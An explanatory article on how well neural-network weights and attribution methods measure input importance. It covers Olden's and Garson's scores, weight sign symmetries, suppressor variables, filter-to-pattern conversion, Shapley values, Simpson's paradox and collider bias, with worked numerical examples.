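*Predicting age at onset of type 1 diabetes in children* applied Olden's method to a network trained on data from Saudi Arabia and concluded that a family history of the disease has no "substantial importance" for the age at onset. That may be true, but the sum could also be near zero because family history goes with earlier onset in some children and later onset in others, and the path weights through different units cancel. An analyst can therefore misread a sum near zero as evidence that an input doesn't matter.

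### Which score performs better

*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tests methods of ranking inputs by importance on artificial data. An earlier paper had compared eight methods on a real ecological data set, where nobody knew the true importance of the inputs. Olden and colleagues defined the relationships in their data themselves, so they could check each method's ranking against the true one. Average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92 for the connection-weight sum and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. The sum was also the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

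By contrast, Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, found Garson's method preferable to the connection-weight sum in every sample he simulated. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared certain methodological shortcomings, and designed his simulation study to avoid them.

The kind of data probably matters a great deal. If the target is a linear function of the inputs, path weights of opposite sign for the same input are a by-product of training. Letting them cancel removes the by-product, while Garson's absolute values count it twice. If the target is a nonlinear function such as |x|, the network uses the opposite signs to represent the bend, and letting them cancel discards what it has learned.

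Two other tests that favored signed scores did use linear data. The blog post *Variable importance in neural networks* (R is my friend, 2013) generated 10,000 observations of eight correlated inputs and a target that was a linear function of them plus noise. A signed version of Garson's score closely matched the true coefficients. The author suggested repeating the exercise with quadratic terms and interactions, where cancellation would matter.

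The other test also shows how a signed sum can fail on linear data. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, simulated a time series in which each value depended on three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

They gave a network the previous 15 values as inputs. To decide which inputs mattered, they shuffled the targets, retrained the network many times and recorded the connection-weight sums that arose by chance. They kept an input only if its real sum was larger than 95% of the chance ones, then retrained and repeated the test. This procedure correctly arrived at the three true inputs and no hidden units. But an intermediate network that still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units predicted almost equally well:

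| Input | True coefficient | Sum, 3 inputs and no hidden units | Sum, 15 inputs and 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ₋₁ | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| xₜ₋₄ | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| xₜ₋₉ | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| xₜ₋₁₂ | 0 | – | 3.498 |
| xₜ₋₁₃ | 0 | – | 3.530 |
| Root-mean-square error | – | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The two largest sums in the bigger network belong to inputs that have no effect on the target. Kingston and colleagues report that the two networks' predictions were nearly identical when plotted. One possible explanation is that these inputs feed a unit whose output is almost always near its limit, where the activation function is nearly flat. The sum would count such a path in full, but the Gaussian form would multiply it by an average slope close to zero.

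The shuffling test can also miss relevant inputs. In the two-unit network for |x|, the sum for x is 0, which is not larger than most chance values, so the test would remove x even though it is the only input that matters.

Pizarroso and colleagues avoid both problems by using local slopes, which depend on the activation functions and the data. They summarize the slopes for each input by their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. On simulated data with the target x₁² − 0.5x₂ plus a little noise, the slopes for x₁ had a mean near 0 but a standard deviation of about 2. The slopes for an irrelevant third input had a mean and standard deviation near 0, so the mean alone did not distinguish the two inputs. By Stein's lemma, the mean slope for independent normal inputs like these equals the input's covariance with the target divided by the input's variance, so a mean slope of 0 also implies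 an overall correlation of 0.

On a data set of iris flowers, the mean slopes resembled the connection-weight sums, and the root-mean-square slopes resembled Garson's scores. The connection-weight sum is closer to an input's average effect, while Garson's score is closer to the typical size of its effect. Which score performs better depends partly on which of these a study uses as its measure of true importance, and this helps to explain how the two simulation studies could disagree.

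Researchers have not settled on one method for measuring the importance of a neural network's inputs. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) repeats the finding that Olden's method outperformed Garson's in various simulations. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses Olden's method but notes that no importance measure for neural networks is a gold standard. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) still used Garson's method.

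### Different weights, same function

A user called rboire asked on a SAS software forum about measuring importance from a network's input weights. A SAS employee advised against it, partly because "completely different sets of weights" can produce the same model. This is easy to show for some activation functions.

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Therefore

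v tanh(w · x + b) = (−v) tanh(−w · x − b)

Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's input weights, bias and output weight leaves its contribution unchanged for every data item. In a network with ten tanh units, any subset can be reversed this way, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of weights give the same function. Reordering the units as well raises the number to about 3.7 billion. An input weight's sign therefore can't be interpreted without the output weight. The path weight is the same in all these versions because both of its factors change sign together.

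For example, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* publishes the weights of a network that estimates the concentration of the pollutant 2-nitrophenol from two electric currents. One current corresponds to 2-nitrophenol and the other to the related compound 4-nitrophenol.

| Unit | Weight on 2-nitrophenol current | Weight on 4-nitrophenol current | Output weight | Path weight, 2-nitrophenol current | Path weight, 4-nitrophenol current |
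|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | −1.511 | 2.358 | −0.271 | +0.41 | −0.64 |
| H2 | 2.728 | −0.632 | 0.329 | +0.90 | −0.21 |
| H3 | −2.119 | 1.830 | −0.370 | +0.78 | −0.68 |

Two of the three hidden units have a negative weight on the current from the substance the network is measuring. But all three path weights for that current are positive, and all three for the other current are negative. If the activation function always rises, an increase in the measured substance's current raises the output through every unit, and an increase in the other current lowers it. The study used Garson's method, which ranked the 2-nitrophenol current first but could not show that the two currents have opposite effects.

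*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* reports that the signs of hidden units' weights differ randomly between networks trained separately on the same data. The study therefore uses absolute values, which removes the arbitrary signs but also the direction of each effect. Path weights would preserve that direction.

The sigmoid that Knittel and colleagues use satisfies s(−z) = 1 − s(z), so reversing a unit's signs preserves the prediction only if vᵢ is added to it. An ordinary network can add vᵢ to its output bias. Visual Neural Decomposition has no output bias, so the sign of a unit's weights is less arbitrary there than in most sigmoid networks.

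A ReLU unit's signs generally can't be changed in this way, but the unit can be rescaled, as described earlier. Rescaling leaves the connection-weight sum unchanged but alters Garson's score with output weights. In the network for |x| + 0.5u, replacing 0.5 max(0, u + 1) with 5 max(0, 0.1u + 0.1) leaves every prediction unchanged but raises u's score from 20% to 71%. Rescaling doesn't affect the version without output weights, but splitting a unit into copies does. Replacing the original unit with four units of 0.125 max(0, u + 1) raises u's score from 33% to 67%. Both versions can therefore reverse their ranking of x and u while the network computes the same function.

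Rescaling and splitting don't change the connection-weight sum, but it differs between the two-unit and three-unit networks for |x|. According to the documentation on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the programming language R, users should not compare the sum's values between different models. The total covariance from the identity is the same in all these cases because it depends only on the data and the predictions. The units' individual shares of it depend on how the network divides the computation among them.

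In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove that the absolute path weights from a unit to the prediction, each the product of the absolute weights along one path, add up to an upper limit on how strongly the prediction can respond to that unit. The proof requires an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, such as ReLU or tanh. The same reasoning gives a limit for each input, Σᵢ |vᵢwᵢₖ|. For |x|, this limit is 2 in the two-unit network and 3 in the three-unit one, although the actual slope is never steeper than 1. A small total therefore proves that an input has little effect, but a large total doesn't prove that the effect is large.

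### Cancellation within one prediction

Inputs can also cancel inside a single unit, and then the unit's contribution may show no sign of them. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, illustrate this with a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

h = max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both symptoms, the weighted sum is −0.1, so the output is 0. The local slope is also 0 for both inputs, so methods based on slopes give both symptoms zero importance, even though the output would have been 0.9 without x₂.

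Dejl and colleagues define such conflicts by switching inputs to a neutral reference value, usually 0. One set of inputs counteracts another if restoring its original values moves the output in the opposite direction to the other set's effect. The conflict's size is the smaller of the two changes, here 0.9. In the networks they examined, an average of 49% of neurons were involved in conflicts that slope-based methods miss. Their method, CAFE, totals positive and negative influences separately so that they don't cancel out. It gave the most accurate scores on artificial models with known conflicts and was competitive with other methods on seven tabular data sets.

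A conflict that can't be seen in one patient can show up across the data set. If the two symptoms are independent and each occurs in half of the patients, the unit is active for the quarter who have chest pain that doesn't worsen with breathing. The covariance with the unit's output is +0.11 for chest pain and −0.11 for worsening with breathing.

Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, also starts from the weights, but divides one prediction among the inputs. The method divides each unit's output by its weighted sum to get a transformation rate, which for a ReLU unit is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. With one hidden layer, an input's share of the prediction is

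xₖ Σᵢ wᵢₖ · (hᵢ/zᵢ) · vᵢ

This is the input's value multiplied by its path weights, counting only the paths that are open for that item.

Oh trained a network to predict house prices around Boston and explained one prediction of about $29,060. Four of the 13 inputs had shares with the opposite sign to their overall correlation with price:

| Input | Overall correlation with price | Share of this prediction ($1,000s) |
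|---|---|---|
| Distance to employment centers | +0.25 | −10.33 |
| Land zoned for large lots | +0.36 | −0.20 |
| Land used for non-retail business | −0.48 | +0.54 |
| Access to highways | −0.38 | +0.36 |

Three of these shares are tiny, but the share for distance is large. Distance was also among the three most important inputs when Oh shuffled each input's values and measured the loss of accuracy. Oh had scaled all inputs to run from 0 to 1, so a negative share means that the open paths from that input have a negative total. In this network, greater distance lowers the predicted price of this house if the other inputs stay the same, even though prices overall tend to be higher farther out.

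The sign of a share also depends on the method's reference value. For the same house, the percentage of lower-status residents has a share of −8.56 under Oh's method, or about $8,560 off the price, and +2.14 under SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Oh's method compares the input with the bottom of its scale, while SHAP compares it with typical values in the data. A low percentage can therefore lower the price in the first comparison and raise it in the second, even though the model's slope for that input is negative in both.

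## Correlated inputs and weights without correlation

A weight can disagree with the overall correlation even in a linear model, which has no hidden units whose effects could cancel. This can happen with just two correlated inputs, because the best weight for one then depends on the information in the other.

### An input that only removes noise

Suppose s is the quantity to predict, and d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with it. One input measures the two together, and the other measures only the disturbance:

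x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best weights, +1 and −1, predict s perfectly, even though x₂ alone carries no information about s. If s and d each have variance 1, x₁ alone explains half of the variance of s, and adding x₂ explains the rest.

An input like x₂ is called a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, so it gives sex a nonzero weight. A clinician who saw this weight might wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

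The weight of −1 correctly describes how the prediction changes if someone changes x₂ and leaves x₁ alone. In the data, however, a rise in d raises both inputs equally, so the prediction has no correlation with x₂, although the model uses x₂ to calculate it.

The same is true of a hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its output is max(0, s), which is unrelated to x₂. If s and d are independent, x₂ and s are also uncorrelated across just the cases where the unit is active.

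### When the sign reverses

Correlated inputs can also give a weight the opposite sign to the overall correlation. Let x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and let the target be

y = x₁ − 0.5x₂

A linear model that predicts y perfectly has a weight of −0.5 on x₂. The overall correlation is positive:

cov(x₂, y) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

var(y) = 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

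correlation = 0.3 / √0.45 ≈ +0.45

Among items with the same x₁, y falls by 0.5 for every unit of x₂. But x₁ is on average 0.8 higher when x₂ is 1 higher, and this raises y by more than x₂ lowers it. With a weight of −0.8 on x₂, the two effects would cancel and x₂ would be a suppressor. With a weight of −1, the correlation between x₂ and y would be about −0.32, the same sign as the weight.

### Filters and patterns

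Brain researchers ran into this problem when they began training linear classifiers on recordings from many channels. They might train a classifier to tell whether a person is imagining moving the left or the right hand, then treat its weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

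They illustrate this with two channels. Channel 1 averages +1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | – |
| Correlation with the condition | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Within each condition, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. When noise pushes channel 1 up, it tends to push channel 2 down, so adding channel 2 cancels some of the noise. Channel 2 fluctuates much less, so it needs a large weight. Adding it twice cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the difference between the conditions unchanged. The true correlation is 0, and the sample value of 0.04 is due to chance.

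Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter. A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and a single weight doesn't show which of these it is doing. Even its sign doesn't show whether the channel rises or falls with the condition. They contrast the filter with an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel.

For linear models, they prove that every set of filters has exactly one corresponding set of patterns:

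A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

Here W has one column of weights for each signal the model extracts, ŝ is the list of extracted signals, and A has one column of pattern values for each signal. For a single signal, the formula reduces to

aₖ = cov(xₖ, ŝ) / var(ŝ)

The pattern value for input k is the slope from a regression of that input on the model's output, so it describes how the input tends to differ when the output is 1 higher. A weight instead describes how the output changes with the input.

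In the two-channel example, the covariance has to include the difference between the conditions. If the conditions are equally common, this raises the variance of channel 1 to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. The calculation is then

Cov(x)w = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

var(ŝ) = 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67

a = (1, 0)

The pattern correctly assigns the signal to channel 1 alone. For y = x₁ − 0.5x₂, the same steps turn the weights +1 and −0.5 into the pattern (1.33, 0.67), whose signs match the overall correlations.

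If the inputs are uncorrelated, each pattern value is the input's weight times a positive number, so the signs of the weights can be trusted. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings rarely meet this condition.

They also point out that for a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each input's covariance with the target. Someone who only wants the overall correlations can therefore calculate them without a model. The conversion is more useful for a signal that isn't a column in the data, such as a hidden unit's weighted sum.

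### The pattern of one hidden unit

A hidden unit's weighted sum zᵢ is a linear function of the inputs, so the conversion applies to it directly. The pattern value for input k is cov(xₖ, zᵢ) / var(zᵢ). For the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂), the pattern is (1, 0), so the unit responds to something present only in x₁.

The conversion corrects for correlations among a unit's inputs, but not for the effects of other units. For example, in the two-unit network for |x|, the unit max(0, x) has a pattern value of 1 for x, although x has no overall correlation with the target. In the covariance identity for normal inputs, the conversion gives only the inner sum, which runs over the inputs.

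It also misses suppression that happens between units. Consider the network

max(0, x₁ + 10) − max(0, x₂ + 10)

If s and d are normal with variance 1, both units are almost always active and the prediction is x₁ − x₂ = s. The second unit receives only x₂, so its pattern value for x₂ is 1, and its output weight is −1. This unit alone doesn't show that x₂ is a suppressor, but the pattern of the whole prediction, cov(xₖ, prediction) / var(prediction), does, because it is again (1, 0).

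The pattern is also limited because it describes the weighted sum, not the unit's output after the activation function. If the inputs are jointly normal and the activation function is increasing, an input's covariance with the weighted sum has the same sign as its covariance with the output. With other data, the signs can differ. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a unit with inputs x and |x| computes max(0, x), giving |x| a weight of 0. The pattern value for |x| is 0, but its correlation with the unit's output is about +0.45. An analyst can avoid this problem by calculating each input's covariance with the output itself.

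### Attribution methods also credit suppressors

Attribution methods give each input a score for its importance, and many of them work on any model. Switching from weights to such a method doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores that several methods give a suppressor. For x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, with weights of +1 and −1 and variances of 1, the results are:

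| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Weight, which is also the local slope | +1 | −1 |
| Increase in mean squared error if the weight is set to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Increase in mean squared error if the input is shuffled | 4 | 2 |

Of the measures based on the model, only the pattern is zero for x₂. Researchers often check an explanation by removing the inputs it ranks highly and measuring how much accuracy drops. A high score for x₂ would pass this check, because the predictions get worse without x₂.

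Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested a larger set of methods on artificial images where they knew which pixels were related to the target. The set included SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one data item. Most of the methods could not tell the informative pixels from suppressors.

Both versions of Shapley values can also credit a suppressor. An item with s = 1 and d = −1 has x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and a prediction of 1. The interventional version gives all the credit to x₂. If s and d are normal, the observational version gives 0.5 to each input, even though it accounts for the correlation between them. An explanation can therefore be "true to the data" and still credit an input that has no overall correlation with the target.

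This happens because x₂ carries information about s once x₁ is known. Ewald and colleagues make a related point about conditional feature importance, a method that replaces an input's values while preserving its relationships with the other inputs. A nonzero score implies that the input is associated with the target given all the other inputs, but the method is unsuitable for finding overall associations.

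### Whether a suppressor should get credit

The main argument for crediting a suppressor is that the model uses it. Changing x₂ changes the prediction, and an account of the model that left this out would be incomplete. Chen and colleagues consider faithfulness to the model the best choice for most uses of explanation methods. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that this faithfulness also makes the interventional version useful for debugging.

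This version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may be rare or physically impossible, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accepts this when the aim is to learn the effect of changing the inputs, but not when it is to learn which inputs carry information. The observational version isn't clearly better in practice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, found that it made analysts significantly more confident but no more accurate.

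Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) object in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people want more from importance scores than a description of the model. Doctors compare the scores with medical knowledge, and scientists look for new relationships in them. For these purposes, the paper proposes a minimum requirement, called the statistical association property, that a method should give an input importance only if the input is associated with the target.

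The paper also discusses what it means for a model to "use" an input. In a hiring model, a weight on a protected attribute such as sex might make the predictions depend on that attribute, or it might remove the attribute's influence from another input. Suppose x₁ = s + d is a test score, where s is ability and d is a bias against one group, and x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ has a weight on x₂, but its predictions depend only on ability. If an auditor saw that weight and had x₂ removed, the model would be left with the biased test score.

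Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define a question formally before designing a method to answer it, because regulators, doctors and developers ask different questions. This argument is more convincing than the view that every score for a suppressor is an error, because such a score may describe the model correctly.

The association requirement also has a serious weakness, because it would force a method to give zero importance to both coins in the earlier two-coin example, although together they determine the target. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) raise this kind of objection to judging inputs one at a time and propose using causal knowledge instead.

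Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, which is true of 15% of patients. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes in this example. But if glucose is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% when C is 20 and only 21% when C is 60, because the larger breakfast explains more of the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make it look as if carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

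Martin and Haufe calculate what one could learn about diabetes from C if someone set the glucose level artificially instead of observing it. Glucose would then carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so C gets no credit. A drawback is that the analyst has to know which variables cause which, and data alone generally can't establish this. Analysts will often lack that knowledge for a data set with hundreds of inputs.

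### Corrections that need only data

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend patterns to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one data item, for example from LIME. It then converts the weights w of this approximation into a pattern, using training items that count for more the closer they are to the item:

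aₖ = local cov(xₖ, w · x) / (local var(w · x) + λ)

The number λ keeps the result stable when there are few nearby items.

One example in the PatternLocal paper has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. A model can recover s₁s₂ as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The local slope of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely 0, so slope-based methods assign importance to x₃, the suppressor. PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of 0 in the paper's derivation and almost 0 in a simulation.

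The derivation uses the covariance of the inputs over the whole data set, so it is exact only for a wide neighborhood. In a very small neighborhood, the inputs vary almost independently of one another and the pattern approaches the ordinary weights. The example also departs from the association requirement, because x₁ and x₂ get credit even though each is unrelated to the target on its own. This credit seems right because the two inputs are informative together.

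Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which the arrangement of simple shapes determined the target. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in most of the nonlinear tests. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothly varying noise, simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model, did as well or better.

The results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. The next table shows how far the importance scores would have to move to match the lesions (lower is better) and how much of the importance fell outside the lesions.

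| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Importance outside lesions, only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal had the lowest distance of the nine methods tested when only the highest scores counted. But Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes between a reference input and the item, did better on the other two measures. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings to match the known answers on a separate set of images. Users with real data don't have those answers, so PatternLocal may do worse for them.

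Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this with 16 attribution methods. The best three of the five brought average scores close to those for data with uncorrelated noise, but the improvement varied widely between attribution methods.

This helps only partly. Sphering, one of the three, turns x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d into (2s + d)/√5 and (−s + 2d)/√5. The best weights on these new inputs are 2/√5 and −1/√5, so the second weight is now half the size of the first instead of equal to it. But the second input is no longer a pure suppressor, because it contains some of s and has a correlation of −0.45 with the target. Its weight is correct for the new input but would mislead anyone who still read that input as x₂.

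### How often suppressors get large weights

Examples built to show suppression can't show how common it is. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, looked for suppression in more realistic data. They took five minutes of resting brain activity from one epilepsy patient, recorded through 38 usable channels, and divided it into trials of two made-up conditions. They then added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition, varying the signal's strength and how many channels received it.

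Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by the size of their weights. Channels without the signal ranked high only when the signal was weak, and in most cases they were unlikely to reach the top ten. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, mainly when the signal was strong. They conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is hard to know whether a particular data set is one of those cases.

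Their result is good evidence that not every large weight belongs to a suppressor. But they used one patient's recordings and did not vary the correlation of noise between channels, which creates suppressors. They also ranked channels by the absolute size of their weights, so the ranking does not test whether the signs were right.

An uninformative input can also get a high score for reasons other than suppression. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photos. In one version of the data, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos. In another it was equally common on both, and in a third it was absent.

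Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. A network trained without the watermark could not have learned to use it as a suppressor, so the watermark's high scores in that network must have come from how the methods respond to conspicuous parts of an image.

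## Units that are active for only part of the data

A hidden unit's weights often apply to only some of the data. A ReLU unit outputs 0 until its weighted sum crosses a threshold, so below it a small change in an input has no effect on the prediction through that unit. Each weight therefore describes only the items above the threshold, where the trend can differ from the one in the whole data set. Correlated inputs can also make a weight disagree with the overall correlation, even when the weight applies to every item.

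Take two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The unit max(0, A + B − 1) is active only when both are 1. Suppose a data set has 200 items, each with a high or a low target:

| | High targets, A = 1 | High targets, A = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | +60 points |
| B = 0 | 16 of 80 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | −30 points |
| All items | 32 of 100 (32%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | −12 points |

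This network reproduces the percentages for all four combinations of A and B:

prediction = 0.5 − 0.3A − 0.3B + 0.9 max(0, A + B − 1)

The terms −0.3A and −0.3B come from two other units, max(0, A) and max(0, B). A has a path weight of +0.9 through the joint unit, but that unit is active for only 20 of the 200 items. Across all 200, A is associated with fewer high targets.

A and B interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Since A is equally common in both groups, the overall difference is the average of the two groups' differences, weighted by group size, or 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 30 = −12 points. If B were 1 for half of the items, the same network would give an overall difference of +15 points, so the sign of the overall trend can change while the weights stay the same.

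### Simpson's paradox

In that table, the two groups have opposite trends. A relation can also vanish or reverse in the whole data set when every group has the same trend. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with figures for 52 patients from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper:

| | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated | Difference |
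|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | +4 points |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | +4 points |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0 |

Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men and women, but not overall. Men recovered more often than women with or without treatment, and they made up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. The larger share of men raised the untreated group's recovery rate enough to hide the difference.

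A network can fit these figures without any interaction, as 0.40 + 0.044T + 0.171M, where T is 1 for treated patients and M is 1 for men. T has a path weight of +0.044, although its correlation with recovery is 0. This is again the effect of correlated inputs, one of which is group membership.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a theorem for two groups showing that Simpson's paradox can't reverse an association if group membership is unrelated to the treatment. In the 200-item table, A is unrelated to B, so the reversal there required an interaction.

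Real data contain such reversals. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the overall fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China. Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman suggest that reversals are uncommon, with a probability of at most 3% in randomly generated tables. But according to the encyclopedia, researchers can divide real data in many ways. A network with many hidden units also divides its data in many ways, which gives a reversal more chances to appear.

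The overall trend is sometimes more informative than the trends within groups. Between 1992 and 2002, average verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, fell among students in every grade band from A+ to C, but the average over all students rose from 501 to 516. Grade inflation can explain this, because the best students in each band moved up to the next one, which lowered the average of the band they left. Someone who looked only at the separate bands might wrongly conclude that students were getting worse. The trend among the cases where a unit is active can likewise depend on how the unit groups the data.

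### What reverses in the voter survey

Knittel and colleagues used their unit cards to find a survey result that resembles Simpson's paradox, but the published figures don't establish that it is one. The data come from AP VoteCast 2018, a survey by NORC at the University of Chicago. The group used the survey's nationally representative sample of 4,913 registered voters and removed questions about particular parties and politicians, which left 67 variables. The target was whether a respondent reported voting for Donald Trump in 2016. 1,625 respondents (33.1%) did, and 43.3% reported voting for Hillary Clinton.

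On the top card, views on the border wall and the Affordable Care Act were, unsurprisingly, strong predictors. Combined with a few further conditions, they defined a group in which 91.3% had voted for Trump. This group included 72.1% of his voters in the survey.

Another card, which overlapped only partly with the top one, led to a less obvious group. Its members were women concerned about climate change who also met three further conditions:

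- They thought the Trump administration's trade policies would help the national economy.
- They thought Black people had at least as many advantages as white people.
- They were sure they had voted in the election.

| Group | Voted for Trump |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 33.1% |
| All women | 29.8% |
| All respondents concerned about climate change | 20.4% |
| Women with all four answers | 84% |
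| Everyone outside that group | 29.7% |

These percentages imply a group of about 300 people that includes roughly one in six of the survey's Trump voters. Knittel and colleagues also tried three standard methods for plotting many-variable data in two dimensions. The group did not form a visible cluster in any of the plots, so the card helped find something those methods would probably have missed.

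Women and people concerned about climate change each supported Trump less than average, but one group consisting entirely of women with this concern supported him far more than average. The figures don't show that being a woman, or being concerned about climate change, went with more support inside the subgroup. Showing this for gender would require comparing these women with men who gave the same four answers, and for climate concern, with women who gave the same other answers but were not concerned.

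Knittel and colleagues report neither comparison. If 90% of the men with the same answers had voted for Trump, women in the subgroup would be less likely than men to support him, just as in the whole sample. The 84% would then be due to the other answers, probably mainly the one about Trump's trade policies.

The philosopher Branden Fitelson distinguishes these two kinds of comparison, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A "conjunctive" comparison compares people who have a whole combination of attributes with everyone else. A "suppositional" one takes some attributes as given and compares people with and without one more. The two disagree in Simpson's table, where treated women recovered more often than untreated women (44% against 40%) but less often than all the other patients combined (14 of 25, or 56%). The survey's 84% against 29.7% is a conjunctive comparison, whereas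 Simpson's paradox concerns suppositional ones.

The condition about having voted also accounts for part of the gap, because leaving out non-voters raises every candidate's share. Almost a quarter of the respondents reported voting for neither Trump nor Clinton, and some of them presumably did not vote. The figures for all women and for everyone concerned about climate change include non-voters, so they are not directly comparable with the 84%.

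If a unit for this group had a positive weight on being a woman, the weight would show only that the unit responds more strongly to women. A network might learn such a weight to compensate for other units that predict too little support among women in the group.

### Correlations that selection creates

Looking only at the items that activate a unit can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the whole data set. Suppose A and B are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a unit is active when A + B exceeds 1. An item with A = 0.1 activates the unit only if B is above 0.9, but an item with A = 0.9 activates it whenever B is above 0.1. A and B are therefore negatively correlated among the items that activate the unit.

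The cases where the unit is active fill a triangle, in which each input has a variance of 1/18 and the two have a covariance of −1/36. Their correlation is therefore −0.5 among these cases, although it is 0 over all the data. If the target is A itself, B has these same correlations with the target, yet the unit's weight on B is positive. A network can contain such a unit and still predict A correctly if other units cancel the effect of B.

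Epidemiologists call this collider bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that it can substantially affect associations in large health studies, whose participants often differ from the general population. Researchers commonly accept that this difference distorts estimates of how common a condition is, but assume that it has little effect on associations.

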